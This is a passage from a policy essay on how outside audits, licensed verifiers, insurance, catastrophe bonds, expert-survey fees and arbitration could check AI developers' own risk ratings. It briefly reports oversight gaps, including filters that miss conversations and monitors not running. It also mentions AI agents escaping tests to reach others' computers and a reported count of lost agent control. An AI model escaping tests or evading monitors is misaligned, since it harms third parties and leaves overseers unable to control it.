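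Illinois's SB 315 instead provides for annual audits. A fixed schedule means that a developer cannot skip the audit in a bad year. But a yearly audit could come after a company had replaced the model that most needed it. Anthropic, for example, released Mythos 5 in June and its successor in September. Annual audits suit matters that change more slowly, such as security and whether the company follows its own framework. Brundage and colleagues would combine them with extra reviews after major releases and serious incidents.

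California has focused on the auditors themselves. In September, Governor Newsom signed SB 813, which creates a framework for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405, which sets up a state registry of AI auditors. The policy group Fathom proposed verification organisations in 2025 as private bodies that a government would license to test whether developers meet safety criteria. Licensing could keep out incompetent assessors, and the threat of losing a licence could discipline the rest. But licences and a registry can do little if developers have no duty to hire an assessor, and lawmakers removed such a duty from SB 53 before passing it.

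Developers that sign the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commit to having qualified, independent evaluators test any model that poses systemic risk, in addition to testing it themselves. They may skip the outside tests if the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if they cannot find a qualified evaluator despite searching early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days. If they cannot find one, they must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. Developers send the evaluators' reports to the EU's AI Office, so the regulator sees unfavourable results even if they are not published.

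Signing the code is voluntary, but the AI Act's duties apply whether or not a company signs, and following the code is a recognised way to show compliance. The exception for a lack of evaluators could matter a lot while the field is so small. A developer with demanding security conditions might find no evaluator who meets them. The tests in the code are also mainly of the model, so they would not show whether a company's monitors were running.

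In July, US representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, which Fathom helped draft. Licensed verification organisations are a key provision, and OpenAI's Chris Lehane says he told one of the act's sponsors that the company supports that provision. The act was still a bill when CNBC reported on it in October. Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, argues that without government oversight, assessors that depend on large laboratories for revenue may start "rubber-stamping" the laboratories' claims. He has an interest in the bill, but the history of credit ratings supports his argument.

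### Who can contradict a developer in public

METR's work at Anthropic has the best record so far, because METR used its access to disagree. It published a different view of whether Anthropic's models had crossed a threshold, revealed that the private report expressed less certainty than the public one, and told readers how much evidence was missing. If METR had not had the right to describe the redactions, readers could not have told a weak case from a strong one that Anthropic had hidden.

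Apollo and Transluce have much of the same protection in their written terms. Transluce has also promised to list what access it asked for, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. The list would let outsiders see a pattern of refusals even if each one had a plausible excuse. Transluce will also use a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum to describe its working conditions. But it could not publicly contradict a claim about a model that OpenAI uses only internally, and Apollo might have to state a conclusion with little of the evidence for it. Neither has yet had to use these terms to publish a finding that OpenAI dislikes.

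The July pilot at OpenAI was much weaker in this respect, however useful it was for finding flaws. Its assessors could report a failed safeguard to OpenAI but could not independently tell the public what OpenAI had removed from their account. Goodfire and Faculty may also improve safety without being able to challenge a risk rating, since Goodfire works mainly for OpenAI's researchers and Anthropic pays Faculty.

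A government institute does not need a developer's fees, and it can risk annoying the developer more easily than a small nonprofit can. But the developer can end the institute's access as long as that access is voluntary. An assessor with a legal right of access and a duty to report to a regulator would be in a stronger position than any of these, even if the public saw only a summary of its findings.

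A developer does not have to change its rating when an outside assessor publicly disagrees. McCandlish replied to METR on the day it published, writing that many of its conclusions matched his own. He promised that within weeks Anthropic would report where it stood relative to its own policy, a determination Anthropic would again make itself.

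## Making a wrong assessment costly: insurance, bonds and binding offers

An insurer that underestimates a risk has to pay the claims, while an outside assessor that makes the same mistake usually loses only some of its reputation. Insurance is the oldest way to back a risk estimate with money, and lawyers and economists have proposed several others that could apply to AI.

### How an insurer checks what a customer tells it

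Suppose a developer wants $50 million of cover for harm its model does to other people. The insurer underwrites the risk by asking about tests, safeguards and past incidents, then estimating how often it will have to pay. If it expects one full payout in 100 years, it needs $500,000 a year for claims, plus its costs and a profit. The developer can lower its premium by understating the danger, so the insurer has good reason to check the developer's answers.

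American Nuclear Insurers, which insures US nuclear plants, employs nuclear engineers, inspects the plants and adds a surcharge to the premium based on what it finds. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, reports that these surcharges correlate with the government regulator's findings.

An insurer can also refuse to cover a customer that has not passed an audit. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a San Francisco start-up, offers up to $50 million of cover to companies that pass tests against the AIUC-1 standard. Outside assessors repeat the tests every quarter. Unlike a developer hiring its own assessor, the insurer has a reason to want strict assessors, because it loses money if they are too lenient.

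Competition can weaken that reason. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the think tank CSIS, describes a study by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff. They found that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, while their security requirements stayed shallow and were enforced unevenly. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, replies that cyber insurers have recently begun to scan customers' systems continuously instead of relying on yearly questionnaires. Trout now works for AIUC, though he finished the research before joining.

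An insurer may be able to refuse to pay a customer that misled it. In 2022 Travelers asked a US court to cancel a cyber policy after a ransomware attack on the customer, International Control Services. The customer had said it protected its systems with multi-factor authentication, but Travelers found that it used this only on its firewall. The customer agreed to the cancellation.

Under English law, the penalty for misinforming an insurer depends on how much the customer was at fault. The Insurance Act 2015 requires a business's statements of fact to be substantially correct, but its statements of belief need only be made in good faith. If a developer carelessly tells its insurer that its filters check every conversation, and the insurer would have charged twice as much had it known about a gap like Anthropic's, the insurer may pay only half of any claim. If the developer lied or was reckless,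 the insurer can pay nothing and keep the premium. A rating of "low" is mostly a statement of belief, so an insurer is better protected if it asks for the facts behind the rating.

When an insurer refuses to pay, anyone the model harmed must rely on whatever money the developer has left. Refusals can also discourage honest record-keeping. According to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, which carries a Wall Street Journal report, the investor David Sacks suggested that insurers could sometimes use a safety problem reported inside a company to deny cover to its directors. That would give directors a reason to act on warnings, but also to prefer that nobody wrote them down.

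Liability insurers can also save money by avoiding blame instead of preventing harm. Trout describes cyber insurers whose lawyers stopped investigators from sharing their findings with the attacked company, in case the findings became evidence of negligence.

### Why insurers are pulling back

Many insurers are trying to avoid AI risk. CSIS reports that more than 60 US insurance groups have filed to exclude AI from policies they sell to businesses, and that state regulators have approved over 80% of such requests. Standard wording for these exclusions has been available since January 2026. The broadest form removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and advertising injury arising from generative AI, according to National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight*. One insurer, W.R. Berkley, proposed to exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a customer could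 be denied cover because of an unproven accusation.

Some insurers have only secured the option to exclude AI risks. AIG, for example, said it had no current plans to use its exclusion. But *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported in November that exclusions were still spreading and most businesses had not checked their policies.

Those exclusions mainly affect companies that use AI. The developers, by contrast, can't find insurers willing to sell them enough cover. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, while Anthropic has agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a single copyright case. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, told the Wall Street Journal that the largest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover if it existed.

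Insurers give several reasons for holding back. They often cannot see how a customer uses AI or whether its controls work, and they have no typical loss on which to base a premium. CSIS lists losses and claims ranging from 812 Canadian dollars, for false advice from an Air Canada chatbot, to Anthropic's settlement. One faulty model could also harm thousands of customers at once. Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon said insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company but not thousands of simultaneous claims, according to AI Central's *The coverage gap*, which cites the Financial Times.

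Insurers' retreat is weak evidence about how dangerous AI is. A high premium would show outsiders how large an insurer thinks the risk is, but an insurer that refuses to quote may be unable to measure it. The retreat may also be temporary. The insurance scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argue that existing policies already pay some AI claims and that a specialist market will develop, as it did for cyberattacks. CSIS is less confident. In research sponsored by Fathom, it recommends licensed verifiers like those Fathom proposed, which could give insurers better information.

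A developer can insure itself through a captive, a subsidiary that covers its parent company. OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered this. A captive can be a sensible way to set money aside, but it provides no outside check because the developer's corporate group still bears the loss.

### Catastrophe bonds

A catastrophe bond gets outside investors to bear a loss that insurers won't. The investors put up the money in advance and lose some or all of it if a specified disaster happens. Insurers have long used these bonds for hurricanes and earthquakes. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, AI Frontiers, 2026) proposes them for AI developers.

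A separate company would hold the investors' money in safe assets, and the developer would pay the investors a yearly fee. If the trigger occurred, the investors' money would be used to compensate victims, up to the size of the bond, even if the developer were insolvent.

A bond's payout trigger is hard to design. Waiting for a court to award damages is accurate but slow. A measurable event, such as an AI system independently gaining access to more than a set amount of resources, is faster but may not coincide with serious harm. Using total losses across the industry avoids arguments over whose model was responsible, but a careful developer's bond can pay out because another developer was careless. Reti and Weil suggest combining triggers, so that a measurable event freezes the money until a court confirms who was liable.

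Investors in a hypothetical one-year, $100 million bond would lose all their money if the trigger occurred. The developer claims the chance of that is 0.5%, which implies an average loss of $500,000. The investors demand $3 million, or 3%, on top of the interest from the safe assets.

Investors who buy the bond at this price must think the risk is below 3%, because at 3% they would expect to lose as much as the developer paid. They want to be paid for bearing risk as well as for their average loss. They will probably earn $3 million, but they might lose $100 million, and the true chance is uncertain. An AI disaster would also probably cut the value of their technology shares.

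Reti and Weil describe the charge on a catastrophe bond as the expected loss plus a multiple of that loss, which has historically been about 2 to 5. If p is the investors' own estimate of the chance and m is the multiple, then

3% = p + m × p, so p = 3% ÷ (1 + m).

| Multiple, m | Investors' estimate, p | Average loss | Charge for bearing risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | $1 million | $2 million |
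| 5 | 0.5% | $0.5 million | $2.5 million |

If the multiple is 5, the investors agree with the developer about the risk, and the whole $2.5 million gap is their charge for bearing it. If the multiple is 2, they think the risk is twice what the developer claims. They would have charged $1.5 million if they had believed the developer, so it pays the other $1.5 million because they don't.

For AI, Reti and Weil expect a multiple of 4 to 6, because the risk is new and hard to model. At that multiple, a 3% charge implies a chance of 0.43% to 0.6%, which supports the developer's claim. A 10% charge would imply a chance of 1.4% to 2%, and the developer's claim would look much too low.

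Outsiders can compare two developers' bonds without knowing the multiple if the bonds have the same trigger and were sold at the same time. If investors charge one developer 3% and the other 6%, they probably think the second is about twice as risky.

But if investors know only what is in the system cards, the price they set will largely reflect the developer's own rating. Reti and Weil therefore want developers to publish risk measures and submit to outside audits, with an independent safety index that raises or lowers each developer's charge. The index would have the same problem as credit ratings if developers chose and paid whoever produced it. Reti and Weil also argue that if the bonds did not sell at plausible prices, that would suggest the risk was higher than developers had assumed. It might, but investors also avoid bonds whose triggers they don't understand.

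The market would start small. Reti and Weil calculate that five developers paying $10 million a year each could support $350 million to $500 million of bonds. Once a developer has sold a bond, the investors bear the loss, so the developer has less reason to be careful until it needs to sell another. Short-term bonds would therefore give it more reason to be careful than long-term ones.

### Fees based on outside forecasts

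A government could charge developers for risks that no private investor will take. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes a compulsory fee for each large training run, based on the damage a disaster would do and the chance that it happens. For a disaster that would cost $1 trillion, the fee would be $1 billion if the chance is 0.1% and $100 million if it is 0.01%.

Trout would get the probability from a regular survey of independent experts and developers, using a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each person gives an estimate and predicts how the others will answer. The survey pays a bonus for answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. If respondents expect 20% of the group to put the chance above 1%, and 40% do, those who gave that answer earn the bonus. People who hold a view tend to think it is more common than others do, so an honest respondent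 expects the group to underestimate how common their answer is. Respondents can therefore expect to earn the most by answering honestly, provided that most of the others do too.

The method can reward forecasts without waiting for a disaster, but if the experts all make the same mistake, no outcome would reveal it. Developers would also still have a reason to understate the risk, because they want a low fee. Trout proposes paying large bonuses, or ignoring a developer's answers when calculating its own fee. A developer could then still raise its rivals' fees by exaggerating the risk, so independent experts would have to greatly outnumber developers.

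Even an imperfect estimate might improve on a flat fee. When the US government charged nuclear plants for this kind of protection, it based the fee on each plant's maximum power output, so careful operators got no discount.

### Making rivals pay

Friedman, in *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*, proposes that if a developer cannot pay in full for a catastrophe it caused, the other leading developers should pay the rest. Suppose a developer causes $300 billion of damage and can pay only $100 billion. A rival responsible for a quarter of the remainder would owe $50 billion. If the chance of this is 0.1% a year, the arrangement costs that rival $50 million a year on average, so the rival would have reason to spend a few million checking the other company's safety.

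A developer's rivals understand the technology better than any insurer, and they have similar models to compare with the developer's. But a developer would be reluctant to let competitors examine its systems, and a competitor might call a model dangerous just to delay its release. A mutual, an insurer owned by the companies it covers, could examine the evidence on behalf of all of them. Large US law firms already insure one another this way, and Trout also favors a mutual for AI developers.

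Friedman would set each company's share by its riskiness, using a formula that might include its computing power and its revenue from AI. Both are easy to check, but they mostly measure size, so a careful developer could owe as much as a reckless one of the same size. A catastrophe could also reduce the value of every AI company just when they had to pay.

### Holding a developer to its own figure

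Another approach lets the developer choose its own figure but requires it to trade at that figure. The Chinese revolutionary leader Sun Yat-sen proposed taxing landowners on values they declared themselves, while giving the government the right to buy the land at the declared value. An owner who declared too little saved tax but might have to sell the land for less than it was worth. The economist Arnold Harberger later suggested giving that right to any buyer.

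To apply this to AI, a regulator could make a developer sell protection against a disaster at a price based on the probability it declares. A developer that declared a 0.5% yearly chance would have to offer anyone, for $500,000, a contract paying $100 million if the disaster happened that year. A buyer who thought the chance was 2% would expect to get back $2 million, a gain of $1.5 million at the developer's expense. The developer could avoid such losses by declaring a high probability, but that would commit it to stronger safeguards.

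Developers would have to sell very large amounts of protection. In the earlier honesty-condition example, a developer gained $200 million from a low rating. If it loses an average of 1.5 cents on each dollar of protection, it would have to sell about $13.3 billion of protection to cancel that gain, and set that money aside so that buyers could rely on being paid. The rule would also need a trigger that outsiders can verify and a ban on sales to anyone who could cause the disaster.

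The developer would reasonably want to be paid for bearing risk, as bond investors are. But if it may charge six times the probability it declares, a developer that declares 0.5% can charge 3% of the payout for protection. A buyer who thinks the true chance is 2% will not buy at that price, so the developer could understate the risk fourfold and lose nothing.

Final-offer arbitration works without a market. Each side submits one figure, and the arbitrator must choose one of the two. Major League Baseball has settled salary disputes this way since 1974. If an arbitrator tends to split the difference, both sides gain by exaggerating, but in final-offer arbitration an extreme figure is more likely to be rejected. Lehman and National Power ended up $23.6 million apart, and the judge awarded National Power $2.14 million. A final-offer arbitrator who agreed with the judge would have had to award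 National Power the full $10.8 million it was asking for, because Lehman's figure was even further from $2.14 million. Under that rule, Lehman would have had a strong reason to ask for less.

For an AI model, the developer and an outside assessor could each submit a probability of disaster, and arbitrators would choose the figure closer to their own estimate to determine the safeguards. The assessor would need a reason to be accurate, and the arbitrators would need access to the same evidence as both sides. They would also have to agree beforehand how to measure closeness. Suppose the developer says 0.1%, the assessor says 2% and the arbitrators think 0.8%. The developer is closer in percentage points (0.7 away, compared with 1.2), but the assessor is closer by ratio, because its figure is 2.5 times the arbitrators' estimate while the developer's is one-eighth of it. Ratios make more sense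 for rare disasters, since eight times the probability means eight times the expected harm.

The method is less effective when nobody can predict what the arbitrators will think. Steven Brams and Samuel Merrill showed in 1983 that the two sides' optimal offers then move further apart. The range of defensible AI risk ratings is wide, so both offers could still be extreme, and the arbitrators would have to adopt one of them.

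### Losses too large to pay and too rare to price

The main objection to all these devices is that the threat of losing money deters a developer only up to the amount it has. The COVID-19 pandemic cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. A developer worth $500 billion that caused the same damage could pay for at most about 3% of the damage. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) estimates that private insurers could cover catastrophes in the low tens of billions of dollars, with some strain, but that much larger ones are almost uninsurable. Insurers also can't use past AI catastrophes to set an accurate price, because there have been none.

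One reply is that premiums and fees cost the developer money before any disaster. Trout argues that even a crude price, based on a company's size and how widely it deploys its models, would discourage the company from taking on too much risk. That is plausible, but such a price would give the developer no incentive to report danger honestly, because it would pay the same whatever it reported.

A stronger reply is that insurers have sometimes priced rare disasters well. A 1981 study inferred from premiums that insurers expected serious damage to a nuclear reactor's core about once in 400 years of operation. A government report had estimated once in 20,000 years. Trout reports that later accident data supported the insurers. But premiums normally include a charge for bearing risk, so part of this apparent foresight may have been a safety margin.

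Insurers have also missed dangers completely. Before the attacks of September 11, 2001, they generally included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge, and the attacks cost them $32.5 billion. Trout concludes that insurers are fairly good at pricing dangers they have identified but fail on those they haven't thought of. AI developers have already described many possible catastrophes, which helps, but insurers would have to price a new model every few months.

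Governments can cover losses that are too large for private companies. Under the US nuclear system, the operator's insurance pays first, then the whole industry contributes, and the government is the last resort. CSIS describes a similar plan for AI, with about $500 million from private insurance and an industry pool in the low tens of billions of dollars. Developers would have less reason to prevent a disaster if taxpayers paid first.

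Courts could also make developers pay more for small failures that might have become large ones. Gabriel Weil has proposed punitive damages for harms that tend to accompany uninsurable risks. Trout objects that courts would be guessing at the connection and that the damages might be unconstitutional. Insurers could apply the same idea without the legal difficulty by covering cases in which a model escapes a test and reaches someone else's computers. OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times, so such cases may be common enough to check a developer's forecast against results within a year or two. The policy would have to pay on evidence from the victims, because a developer could protect its record by not reporting an escape that only it knew about.
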